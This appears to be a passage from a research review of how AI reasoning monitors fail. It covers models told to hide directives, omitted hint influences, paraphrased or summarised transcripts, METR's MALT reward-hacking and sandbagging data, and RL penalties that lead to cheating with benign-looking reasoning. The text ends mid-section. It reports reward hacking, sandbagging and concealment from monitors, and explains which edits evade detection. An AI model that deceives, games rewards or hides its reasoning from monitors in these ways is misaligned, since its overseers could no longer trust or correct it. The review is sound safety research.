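The simplest way to change what an agent writes is to tell it what to leave out. If only some agents receive the instruction, the change is class-dependent, so it could reverse a monitor's ranking. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* reports the closest case with a monitor that reads text, in which one model's score fell well below chance. However, the monitor's task was to detect hidden instructions, and the ones it ranked backwards were harmless.

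### A hidden directive and a ban on mentioning it

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Each prompt contained a hidden directive and forbade the assistant to refer to its instructions. In each pair, one directive was harmless, such as always using metric units, while the other would hurt the user, for example by recommending a fictional investment or slipping a vulnerability into code. Eight reasoning models answered the same user question four times under each prompt.

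The monitor, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, read only the reasoning. It gave each trace a score from 0 to 100 for suspicion that the assistant was following a hidden directive, and scores of 50 or more counted as flags. All of these traces came from prompts with a directive, so the researchers could not use them to measure the false positive rate. To measure it, they ran the same tasks without the directive and collected 1,520 control traces.

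| Model | Controls flagged | Harmless directives flagged | Harmful directives flagged | AUROC, harmless against controls | AUROC, harmful against controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 64% | 94% | 0.841 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19% | 69% | 99% | 0.763 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 75% | 99% | 0.508 | 0.767 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.5% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 0.535 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% | 54% | 93% | 0.518 | 0.809 |
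| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.5% | 99% | 99% | 0.593 | 0.833 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.5% | 100% | 99% | 0.737 | 0.911 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 59% | 96% | 0.377 | 0.765 |

Harmful directives remained detectable in every model. The researchers describe detection of harmless directives as "at or below chance" in four models, but three of those values (0.508, 0.518 and 0.535) are slightly above 0.5, meaning detection collapsed to near chance. Only GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, fell below 0.5.

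The paper gives confidence intervals for the difference between each model's two AUROCs, which for GLM-5.1 is 0.388 (95% interval 0.332 to 0.445), but not for whether 0.377 is reliably below 0.5. Judging by the flag rates, the monitor seems to have scored one trace per task, or 100 harmless traces against 200 controls for GLM-5.1. The usual standard error formula then gives a rough estimate of 0.033, and an interval from about 0.31 to 0.44. The formula treats traces as independent, although many share a task, and GLM-5.1 has the lowest value of eight models, so some of its distance from 0.5 may be luck. But luck alone would rarely produce a value this low, so 0.377 is probably a reversal.

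The reversal is clear only in the scores. At the threshold of 50, the monitor flags 59% of GLM-5.1's harmless directives and 65% of its controls, for an AUROC of 0.47. With samples of this size, a six-point gap could easily be noise. Qwen3-235B's scores are at chance overall, but the monitor flags 75% of its harmless directives and 58% of its controls, for an AUROC of 0.585. The researchers' conclusion that all four models completely conceal a harmless directive is therefore too strong.

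### What the monitor ranked backwards

For GLM-5.1, the monitor rated reasoning under a harmless hidden directive as less suspicious than reasoning under no directive. It did not rate reasoning under harmful directives as less suspicious than either group. Of the eight models, GLM-5.1 has the largest gap between the AUROCs for harmful and harmless directives.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to catch. An operator looking only for harm might welcome low scores for harmless directives, since flags on those would be false alarms. But for one who wants to detect every undisclosed instruction, the monitor performs worse than chance on GLM-5.1's harmless ones. Either operator would also have to deal with flags on 65% of the model's ordinary reasoning.

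The labels are based on the prompts the models received, whether or not the models obeyed them. Even the harmful column therefore measures how well monitors detect an instruction to misbehave, rather than misbehaviour itself.

The researchers also used a cruder detector, which searched the reasoning for 25 phrase patterns that refer to instructions or to the ban. It found a match in 7.8% of GLM-5.1's traces with harmful directives and 11.0% of those with harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-14B's rates were 43.4% and 29.5%. Anyone relying on the phrase search would have concluded that GLM-5.1 hides both kinds of directive well, although the language model flagged 96% of the harmful ones.

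### Conflict with the persona

The researchers attribute the gap between harmful and harmless directives to a conflict within the prompt. Each prompt casts the assistant as an expert, and a harmful directive usually contradicts what such an expert would recommend. On their account, this contradiction exposes the directive.

In the original prompts, the harmful directives also conflicted with the persona. To separate harm from conflict, the researchers wrote harmful directives that fitted the persona and harmless ones that conflicted with it, then tested all four combinations on two models. Judges who did not know the intended category rated each directive for harm and for fit with the persona.

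| Directive | Mean suspicion, Qwen3-14B | Mean suspicion, GLM-5.1 | Rated harm | Rated fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, fits the persona | 50.5 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 78.7 |
| Harmless, clashes | 71.3 | 76.5 | 8.9 | 51.2 |
| Harmful, fits the persona | 68.0 | 77.7 | 22.7 | 58.3 |
| Harmful, clashes | 79.0 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 8.1 |

A regression of suspicion on both ratings used 584 observations from the two models. Raising fit by one standard deviation lowered suspicion by 8.66 points (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹²). Raising harm by one standard deviation increased suspicion by 1.45 points, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.221).

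The experiment only partly separated harm from conflict with the persona. Judges gave the harmful directives that fit the persona a harm rating of only 22.7, compared with 72.1 for those that clashed with it, which made it hard to estimate the separate effect of harm in the regression. The researchers therefore treat the result as support for the conflict account, not as definitive proof of the cause. Most of the difference in the averages is between the harmless directives that fit the persona and all the others. In GLM-5.1, suspicion rises by almost 30 points from the first row to the second, while harm barely changes.

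Conflict explains why harmful directives score above harmless ones, but not why GLM-5.1's harmless directives score lower than no directive at all. A directive that fits its persona perfectly might leave nothing for the monitor to detect, but AUROC would then be 0.5. AUROC can fall below 0.5 only if something in the prompt makes the reasoning look more innocent than usual.

### What else differed between the prompts

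The appendix of *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* contains a full pair of prompts about investment advice that suggests what this might be. The harmless prompt describes a retirement planner who favours conventional target-date index funds. It instructs the assistant to consider which approaches have merit and includes sample reasoning that compares several options before choosing one. The harmful prompt describes a strategist who favours holding very few stocks, and instructs the assistant to build towards that conclusion.

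The main text describes the persona as fixed within each pair, but in this pair the persona and the sample reasoning both change along with the directive. Any difference between the two sets of traces could come from those changes as well as from harm.

The sample reasoning is especially important because the monitor's instructions list weighing options on their merits as a sign of ordinary reasoning, and working backwards from a fixed position as a sign of a hidden directive. If this pair of prompts is typical, the harmless prompt steers the model towards reasoning that the monitor would classify as ordinary, while the harmful prompt steers it towards reasoning that the monitor would attribute to a hidden directive.

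The ban could push in the same direction. The monitor treats references to instructions, formats and constraints as suspicious, and the ban discourages some of these references. Without the ban, a model may mention such things freely while doing nothing wrong. The monitor flagged GLM-5.1's ordinary reasoning in 65% of controls, so a directive prompt could lower that rate substantially. It flagged only 5% of Qwen3-14B's controls, so that rate had little room to fall.

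This explanation is a conjecture, and it depends on what the control prompt contained. The paper describes the control as the same task with no directive planted, but does not reproduce the prompt. If the controls also lacked the persona, the ban and the sample reasoning, the comparison measures the combined effect of all three and the directive. Controls that dropped only the directive would show how much of the reversal it causes.

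Some evidence suggests that harmless directives left information in the reasoning even when the suspicion scores did not reflect it. The monitor also had to guess what the hidden directive was. Among traces that passed the phrase search, its guesses named the specific target of a harmless directive 72.1% of the time and of a harmful one 82.1% of the time. When the researchers checked guesses on control traces against a directive that nobody had planted, 11.7% matched. These figures pool all eight models, so they don't show that GLM-5.1's reasoning was equally revealing. An operator also couldn't use the guesses directly as a detector, because checking them requires already knowing the directive.

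### Concealed instructions against casual remarks

Explicitly asking a model to conceal an influence can make that influence easier to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* compares two ways of delivering the same nudge to seven reasoning models. In one version, the prompt mentions an irrelevant detail in passing, such as that an airline has faced criticism over its labour practices. In the other, the prompt tells the model to act on the detail and hide that it has done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 is told which detail to look for and reads the reasoning.

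Readers can check for reversals using the paper's true positive and true negative rates. The table compares cases where the nudge changed the model's behaviour with cases where it was present but had no effect.

| Task | Delivery | Changed cases flagged | Unchanged cases flagged | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | Aside | 16% | 3% | 0.57 |
| Choosing between two options | Instruction to conceal | 62% | 39% | 0.62 |
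| Giving a rating | Aside | 57% | 28% | 0.65 |
| Giving a rating | Instruction to conceal | 69% | 47% | 0.61 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | Aside | 19% | 9% | 0.55 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | Instruction to conceal | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |
| Writing code | Aside | 93% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Writing code | Instruction to conceal | 94% | 15 of 15 cases | No reliable estimate |

(For the multiple-choice questions, the "aside" is a pattern in the position of the correct answers in worked examples.)

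Every flag with a reliable estimate does better than chance, so the low detection rates for asides are missed detections rather than reversals. The estimate in the last row is unreliable because nearly every model changed its code as instructed, leaving only 15 unchanged cases. The monitor flagged all 15, and the flag's estimated AUROC is 0.47. But the 95% interval for the share of unchanged cases that the monitor would pass runs from 0 to 20%, so the AUROC could be as high as 0.57.

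In the two-option task, the instruction to conceal nearly quadrupled the detection rate but raised AUROC only from 0.57 to 0.62, because false alarms rose too.

An ordinary instruction reduced detection more than a request for secrecy did. Developers might reasonably tell a model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. In the two-option task, such an instruction cut the detection rate for asides from 16% to 5%, while the asides kept nearly all their influence on the answers. If the false positive rate stayed at 3%, the flag's AUROC would be about 0.51, barely above chance.

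The researchers partly restored detection by making the nudge harder to act on without written reasoning. They replaced a single fact about a company with a chain of ownership links scattered through the prompt. For the nudges they could convert this way, the detection rate in the two-option task rose from 12% to 51%.

### Reasoning and final answers as channels

Models also leave influences out of their final answers without being told to. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words associated with each hint, such as "professor" for a hint that cited a professor's opinion.

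| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Both | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all cases. Among cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the final answer omitted it 63% of the time. The share of cases where a model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

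Many of the answers that didn't acknowledge a hint were a single letter, so not every omission is an attempt to hide something. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 final answers, whereas 93% of its reasoning traces contained a matching word. But Young also found answers containing an invented medical justification that was absent from the reasoning, and a GPT-OSS-120B trace that contained a plan to leave a point out.

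The word search makes the exact percentages uncertain. It can miss paraphrases, and common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. Reasoning traces are also much longer than answers, so they have more chances to match. Young estimates that cut-off outputs inflated the 55.4% by at most about three points. Some models would also have chosen the wrong option without the hint. More importantly for reversals, the analysis leaves out cases in which the model ignored the hint, so it has no false positive rate and can show only omission.

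In the hidden-directive experiment, the reasoning also contained more information than the answer. On matched items, the monitor named the directive's target 80.6% of the time from the reasoning and 58.2% of the time from the final answer alone.

### Monitoring misleading medical context

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two channels using graded monitor scores and honest cases. They added a false sentence to medical questions, either making up clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserting that the option was correct. A small monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. The monitor received the original question but not the false sentence.

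The misbehaving class here contains cases where the model adopted the wrong option, and the honest class contains answers to the same questions without the false sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the monitor with a general prompt and with one that described signs of outside influence.

| Model and channel | AUROC, general prompt | AUROC, guided prompt | Caught at 5% false positives, general | Caught at 5% false positives, guided |
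|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B, answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 46% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer | 0.73 | 0.72 | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, answer | 0.72 | 0.72 | 11% | 19% |

Reading the reasoning helped greatly with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. With R1-14B, a much smaller model from DeepSeek, monitors ranked cases no better from the reasoning than from the answer. The guided prompt still caught more cases in R1-14B's reasoning at a low false alarm rate, even though AUROC fell slightly. These gains may be smaller on new data, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the guidance after studying the same cases. Outside monitors do not have access to GPT-5.4's reasoning.

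None of these channels fell below chance, even when the text never mentioned the false sentence. In these silent cases, the lowest AUROC was 0.58 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.61), for R1-14B's reasoning under the guided prompt. The highest was 0.77, for gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but that figure is based on only 29 cases.

A simpler monitor, such as a rule that flags any final answer mentioning the false sentence, might not have stayed above chance. The published figures imply that, when the sentence was a bare assertion, R1-14B mentioned it in about 23% of the answers that adopted the wrong option and in about half of the rest. The rule would therefore flag resistance more often than compliance, much like a monitor that flags honest agents for naming a shortcut they reject. This calculation is rough because "the rest" includes responses with no readable answer, and there could be enough of those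 to account for the difference. For the other two models, the rule would flag compliance more often than resistance. The language-model monitor stayed above chance on R1-14B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.76, depending on the prompt, when distinguishing cases where the model adopted an assertion or fabricated evidence from cases where it resisted.

Linzmayer and Elhadad report one set of values well below chance, from 0.28 to 0.41. This check compared questions on which the model adopted the wrong option with questions on which it resisted, and the monitor read only the question with the false sentence, not the model's output. They interpret the result as showing that the monitor could not separate the two groups, but values this low, with hundreds of cases in each group, indicate a reversed ranking. One possible reason is that the most suspicious-looking sentences are also the easiest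 for a model to reject. Another is that the check pooled different kinds of false sentences. If the monitor rates fabricated evidence as more suspicious than a bare assertion, its ranking will suffer because models adopt bare assertions more often. In either case, the reversal comes from differences between the questions, since the monitor had no agent text to misread.

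## Rewording, shortening and summarising the reasoning

Text can also change after an agent has written it. A company may show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, and researchers reword transcripts to test how well a monitor performs. The agent doesn't have to conceal anything in either case, unlike when it was prompted not to mention its instructions.

A rewrite can affect a frozen monitor in three ways. It can remove a cue the monitor relies on, which narrows the gap between the two classes. It can move all the scores up or down together. It can also add new cues, because the rewriting model tends to use certain phrasings that the monitor may score as suspicious or benign.

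A shift in scores affects AUROC far more when the rewrite changes only one class. In the earlier worked example of a threshold failure, every score dropped by 35 points and AUROC stayed at 0.92. If a rewrite caused the same drop in the misbehaving transcripts alone, their average would fall from 70 to 35, below the honest average of 40, and AUROC would fall to 0.41. If it instead raised their scores by 35 points, AUROC would rise almost to 1.

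Rewriting both classes alike should therefore usually leave AUROC unchanged or lower it towards 0.5. Rewriting mainly the misbehaving transcripts can move AUROC in either direction, and takes it below 0.5 if the monitor scores the rewritten transcripts as less suspicious than the unaltered honest ones. However, a rewriter applied to every transcript may still treat the classes differently, because its changes depend on the content. For example, a summariser could tone down a dishonest agent's plan to cheat but keep an honest agent's remark that cheating would be possible.

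### Paraphrase and the detection of machine-written text

None of the studies examined clearly shows a monitor performing worse than chance because of paraphrase alone. The most direct measurements come from a related field, the detection of machine-written text, where machine text corresponds to misbehaviour and human writing to honest work.

An early result fits the milder half of the prediction. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), paraphrasing the machine text cut the AUROC of a detector called DetectGPT from 0.965 to 0.598, which is most of the way to chance (0.5) but still above it.

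*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests the effect of paraphrasing both human and machine text. The researchers generated five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine documents, then scored the paraphrases with Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT. They hoped that paraphrasing every document before scoring would defend the detector against people who disguise machine text.

| Text scored | Mean score, machine | Mean score, human | Gap | AUROC |
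|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 4.56 | −0.24 | 4.80 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrases of both | −0.50 | −1.68 | 1.18 | 0.81 |

As predicted, AUROC fell towards 0.5 without reaching it. The AUROC of a simpler detector, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, fell from 0.86 to 0.63. The researchers conclude that a paraphrase mostly reflects the paraphraser, so it overwrites the signs of authorship that the detector uses.

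In the same figures, paraphrased machine text averaged −0.50, slightly below the −0.24 of untouched human text. Paraphrasing only the machine text would therefore put the two averages in the wrong order. If the scores are normally distributed with the spreads that the two AUROCs imply, the AUROC for this comparison would be roughly 0.45, which is indistinguishable from chance with 100 documents in each class. This is the closest the evidence comes to a reversal by paraphrase, and it is inferred from averages.

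Paraphrasing does not always lower the scores, either. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the researchers also tested machine documents that a paraphrase attack had reworded. The detector ranked these against human text with an AUROC of 0.96, and it ranked the originals equally well. Elsewhere in the paper, paraphrasing made text look more machine-like.

### Reworded requests

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested a harsher kind of rewording. Their monitors classify user requests as harmful or harmless, so the reworded text is the prompt rather than anything an agent wrote. Most of the monitors read a model's activations. One of these, Latent Guard, compares the activations on a new request with the averages for known harmful and known harmless requests.

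The test set contained 2,248 requests, reworded in a strongly class-dependent way to make each look as if it belonged to the wrong class. The rewording added slang or misspellings to some harmful requests, and to others an argument that made them sound legitimate. It added a violent-sounding word or two to some harmless requests.

On familiar requests, the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded set, Latent Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 across 15 models, with a median of 0.62, so it stayed above chance (0.5). A classifier that only counts words and word pairs scored 0.75, beating Latent Guard in every model, though it was trained on more examples.

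Mishra and colleagues also measure a "rewording drop", which is how far AUROC falls when only one class is reworded. They compute the AUROC of the original requests against ordinary requests from the other class, then subtract the AUROC of the reworded versions against those same ordinary requests. Putting harmful requests in a persuasive argument lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by between 0.10 and 0.37, and the loss persisted when the researchers gave it more training data. A drop of 0.37 takes a monitor below chance only if its AUROC started under 0.87. The same persuasion did not lower the AUROC of a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class, so the drop depends on the detector as well as on the rewording.

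One part of the test placed 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests inside the same style of jailbreak, a wrapper meant to get past a model's refusals. At its published threshold, Latent Guard passed 11% of the harmful requests and flagged 79% of the harmless ones when it read Gemma-3-12B. When it read Qwen3-32B, it passed 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. The wrapper left most scores above the threshold with Gemma and below it with Qwen, but the AUROC of the flag was similar for both, at 0.55 and 0.59. Across all 15 models it was between 0.52 and 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

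Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that reads the request itself, failed almost entirely because of its threshold. No type of rewording lowered its AUROC by more than 0.03. But of the requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they came with a persuasive argument. An operator who looked only at the flags would think the classifier could no longer tell requests apart, although it still ranked them almost as well as before.

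### MALT and its edited reasoning

The largest test on agents' own reasoning comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2025 it released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some agents had cheated on their own initiative by exploiting the way a task was scored, which is known as reward hacking. Others had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, mostly because a prompt told them to. Another 1,014 transcripts were honest runs that people had checked.

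The dataset includes reasoning for 4,426 runs. METR had a language model edit this reasoning in four ways, based on hard-to-read reasoning that real models had produced.

| Variant | What the editing model had to do |
|---|---|
| Summarised | Keep the key information in at most half the length |
| Vague | Rewrite in terse phrases that a person would struggle to follow |
| Mixed languages | Alternate between languages, using non-Latin alphabets |
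| Irrelevant detail | Scatter unrelated musings through the original reasoning |

On the unedited transcripts, the best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR reports that monitors performed similarly on all four variants.

The prediction implies this result for a two-sided rewrite that leaves the cues in place. The editing model rewrote the reasoning from both honest and misbehaving runs, under instructions to preserve the content. For the vague and padded variants, it was specifically instructed to keep any thoughts about sabotage, refusal or whether the task was a test. In the sample that accompanied the vague instructions, the rewritten reasoning is barely coherent but still contains the words "definitely should sabotage real thing".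 Capable language models can evidently follow bad prose, but the result doesn't show how they would handle a rewrite that omitted the thoughts about sabotage.

The test is also weak for reward hacking. Fewer than half of the roughly 100 reward-hacking runs include reasoning, and hiding it barely affected how well monitors detected the hacking, since the cheating usually shows in the code. Rewording the reasoning was therefore unlikely to reduce detection much. Sandbagging is the more informative case because hiding the reasoning made it harder to detect.

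When METR built the dataset, agents told to sandbag often wrote that they were "supposed to" sabotage the task. This would have made detection too easy, so METR used a model to change such phrases to "I want to". It ran every reasoning trace through this step, including those from agents that had received no such instruction, so that signs of editing would not reveal the misbehaving runs.

The classes also still differed in which models produced the runs. All 1,505 runs in which a prompt induced the behaviour came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 988 of the 1,014 checked honest runs came from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. If a monitor rates one model's style as more suspicious than another's, that bias affects the 0.91, much as it affected the result for the pool of verbose and terse transcripts. It could have raised or lowered the 0.91.

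### Reasoning borrowed from another question

A one-sided change can also make a monitor better. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to use hints, which were remarks from the user that named the correct answer. A case counted as relying on the hint if the model gave the hinted answer with the remark and a different answer without it. A second language model was trained on labelled examples to classify, from the reasoning and the answer, whether the first model had relied on the hint.

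On commonsense questions, this monitor had an average AUROC of 0.68. The researchers then replaced the reasoning, only in the hint-reliant cases, with reasoning from a randomly chosen example. This removed any sign of the hint in the original reasoning, yet average AUROC rose to 0.82.

This happened because the monitor had learned to detect reasoning that did not fit the answer. Ferreira and colleagues found that in mathematics problems, the answer contradicted the last step of the working in 79% of hint-reliant cases and 4% of the others. On commonsense questions, where almost any answer can be made to sound reasonable, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen answer in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. Borrowed reasoning almost always creates a mismatch, so it contains more of the cue that the monitor uses.

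A simple rule that flags every mismatch between reasoning and answer on the commonsense questions would have an AUROC of 0.60 on the original text. Using borrowed reasoning in only the hint-reliant transcripts would help this rule. The opposite edit, making the reasoning fit the answer in only those transcripts, would lower its AUROC to 0.465, slightly below chance, because the rule would then flag none of the hint-reliant cases and 7% of the rest. Borrowed reasoning would hurt a monitor that searched for mentions of the hint, because it would remove those mentions.

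The experiment used one small model that the researchers had trained to follow hints, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger models. Its direction is still useful because it shows that a rewrite affecting only misbehaving transcripts does not always cause a reversal. The outcome also depends on which cue the monitor uses.

### When shorter text helps

A rewriter that sees only the transcript can't add information about whether the agent misbehaved. An ideal monitor would therefore never do better with a shortened version than with the original. Real monitors sometimes do, because they miss things in long transcripts.

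*Extract-and-Evaluate Monitoring Can Significantly Enhance CoT Monitor Performance (Research Note)* exploits this with two monitors. The first reads the whole transcript and picks out possibly suspicious passages. The second scores the agent using only the task and those passages. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate by 12 percentage points on average, and by 27.3 points when the second monitor was a stronger model. In follow-up work, *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, the method beat the next-best one by 16.8 points in one test of sabotaged code, but in other settings it was sometimes only about as good as the alternatives.

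A transcript can also be too long for a monitor to read. This happened to the weaker monitors in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), where agents worked on a software task while secretly completing a second one. METR gave each overlong transcript a suspicion score of 0, which affected 23% of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of these transcripts included the agent's reasoning. If the secret task makes misbehaving runs longer, they will receive more of these zeros than honest runs do. That alone could push a weak monitor's ranking below chance, even if it correctly judged every transcript it could read.

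Models can also learn to write shorter reasoning in the first place. Unlike when a finished transcript is shortened, the missing information may never have been written down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studies models whose reasoning became harder to monitor after such compression, and its remedy targets reasoning that lacks the information a monitor needs. Missing information would make a monitor's performance collapse to chance, but a reversal to below chance would require some further difference between the classes.

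### Monitors that see only the provider's summary

Outside monitors can often read only a summary of a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, developers who used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 received a summary, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided the raw text. The paper lists Claude Opus 4 as providing raw reasoning to developers, but METR received only summaries for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of commercial models is more detailed than the summaries their providers display.

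METR's secret-task experiment gives the best available indication of how useful a summary is to a monitor. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's raw reasoning. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, then averaged the results over several monitors. The figures below include a correction from July 2026, and the last column is calculated from the catch rate and the 5% false-positive rate.

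| Agent | What the monitors read | Secret tasks caught | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Outputs and actions | 52% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | The same plus raw reasoning | 80% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outputs and actions | 72% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same plus summarised reasoning | 78% | 0.87 |

Raw reasoning added 28 points and summarised reasoning added 6, but the summaries may not be the reason for the difference. METR suggests that monitors already caught Claude so often that reasoning had less to add. METR also warns against comparing the two agents' results directly, because they cover different sets of runs. Each threshold depends on about six honest runs, so individual results are noisy.

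Monitors that read the summary did a little better than monitors that read none of the reasoning, so this result does not resemble a reversal. The design would hide a threshold failure, though, because the researchers set a new threshold for each combination of monitor and agent. An operator who calibrated a monitor on raw reasoning and then switched to summaries without resetting the threshold could still encounter that failure.

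The edited runs in MALT allow a cleaner comparison, since monitors read the same reasoning in full and summarised to half its length, and did about equally well. But that summariser was instructed to keep all the key information. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, providers write their summaries partly to limit the leakage of sensitive material, and an agent's plan to deceive someone might count as sensitive. A summariser that cut such plans from misbehaving agents' transcripts but kept honest agents' harmless but odd-looking remarks would make a class-dependent change, which can reverse a monitor's ranking. A provider could check for this by running one frozen monitor on the raw and summarised versions of the same labelled transcripts and comparing the two AUROCs.

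## Training that penalises what the monitor flags

Training can change an agent's text more thoroughly than an instruction or a rewrite, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earns reward more common. If a developer includes the monitor's verdict in the reward, the text changes in response to the monitor itself. The usual method subtracts the monitor's score:

reward = task reward − α × monitor score

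Here α sets the size of the penalty. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts with above-average reward more likely. An attempt may get a low score from the monitor because the agent behaved honestly, or because it misbehaved but wrote less suspicious text. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases, so training favours any change that lowers the score, whether or not behaviour improves.

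*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a coding task that shows when cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt. The model gets 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, which it can also do by replacing the tests with its own. Each flag from the monitor subtracts 3. Honest attempts pass the tests about 35% of the time. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the average reward is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 for cheating and 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25 for an honest attempt.

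Honesty earns more reward than cheating only while the monitor catches at least 75% of cheating. If the text changes enough to lower the catch rate to 70%, cheating earns more, with an average reward of 1.4, even though the monitor's flag still has an AUROC of 0.80. Penalties can therefore fail to stop misbehaviour while the monitor performs well above chance.

There is less reason to expect the penalty to push a monitor far below chance, because the penalty acts most strongly on whichever text the monitor flags most. Once the monitor flags honest and misbehaving transcripts equally often, training penalises both at the same rate. Misbehaving transcripts could still end up looking slightly more innocent than honest ones, for example if the model misbehaves in almost every attempt and training has few honest transcripts to act on.

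### From the first demonstration to a measured collapse

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) were the first to demonstrate this loop. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they put a chain-of-thought monitor into the reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises the outcome as reward hacking with benign-looking reasoning. Zhou and Tao (2026) write in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the penalty can suppress the visible evidence faster than the behaviour. As described, the result is missed detection. To perform worse than chance, the monitor would also have to flag honest reasoning more often than the benign-looking hacks.

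Anwar and colleagues followed the same loop over time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, showing it two tests for each and holding back a third as an independent check on its behaviour. Another copy of the original model served as the monitor. Cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned, and the monitor failed to detect it.

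An estimate of how much the reasoning revealed about the final code fell along with the monitor's accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests the text was losing information, which points to a collapse rather than a strong reversal. A language model still rated the final version of the reasoning 4.0 out of 4 for how easily a person could follow it, but only 1.7 for how completely it explained the answer.

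*Monitorability Is Trainable* gives both error rates for a model trained in the same way. The researchers chose a saved version that often failed the held-out tests and concealed this in its reasoning. It cheated on 86.3% of problems. A frozen monitor that read only the reasoning flagged 1.4% of the cheating transcripts and 2.9% of the others, giving an AUROC of 0.4925.

That is nominally below chance, but it is better described as a collapse. In a test of 1,000 outputs, about 137 would be free of cheating, and a flag rate of 2.9% would mean four flags among them, compared with two at the 1.4% rate. Even if the monitor had flagged no cheating, a false positive rate of 2.9% could only have lowered the AUROC to 0.486. The researchers selected this version for its concealment, so it isn't a typical result of such training.

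Penalising or rewarding the reasoning doesn't always cause this problem. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predict the effect from how the reward on the reasoning relates to the reward on the outcome. The two are in conflict if a coding agent earns reward for passing tests by any means but loses reward for writing about cheating. On a problem it can't solve honestly, it can get full reward only by cheating without writing about it. A reward for tidy formatting would be orthogonal, since it has no bearing on whether the agent cheats. The two rewards would be aligned if the rewarded reasoning also supported the rewarded behaviour.

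Zhou and Tao report that conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it, and that Kaufmann and colleagues observed this on Python problems. Penalising what the monitor flags changes the text of a cheating agent more than that of an agent that isn't cheating, which has much less to leave out.

### Equal scores with very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low score at the end of training shows that the penalty worked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on Python problems with one visible test each. The main way to cheat was to hard-code the answer to that test. They also ran tests hidden from the model, and defined the hacking share as the proportion of outputs that passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

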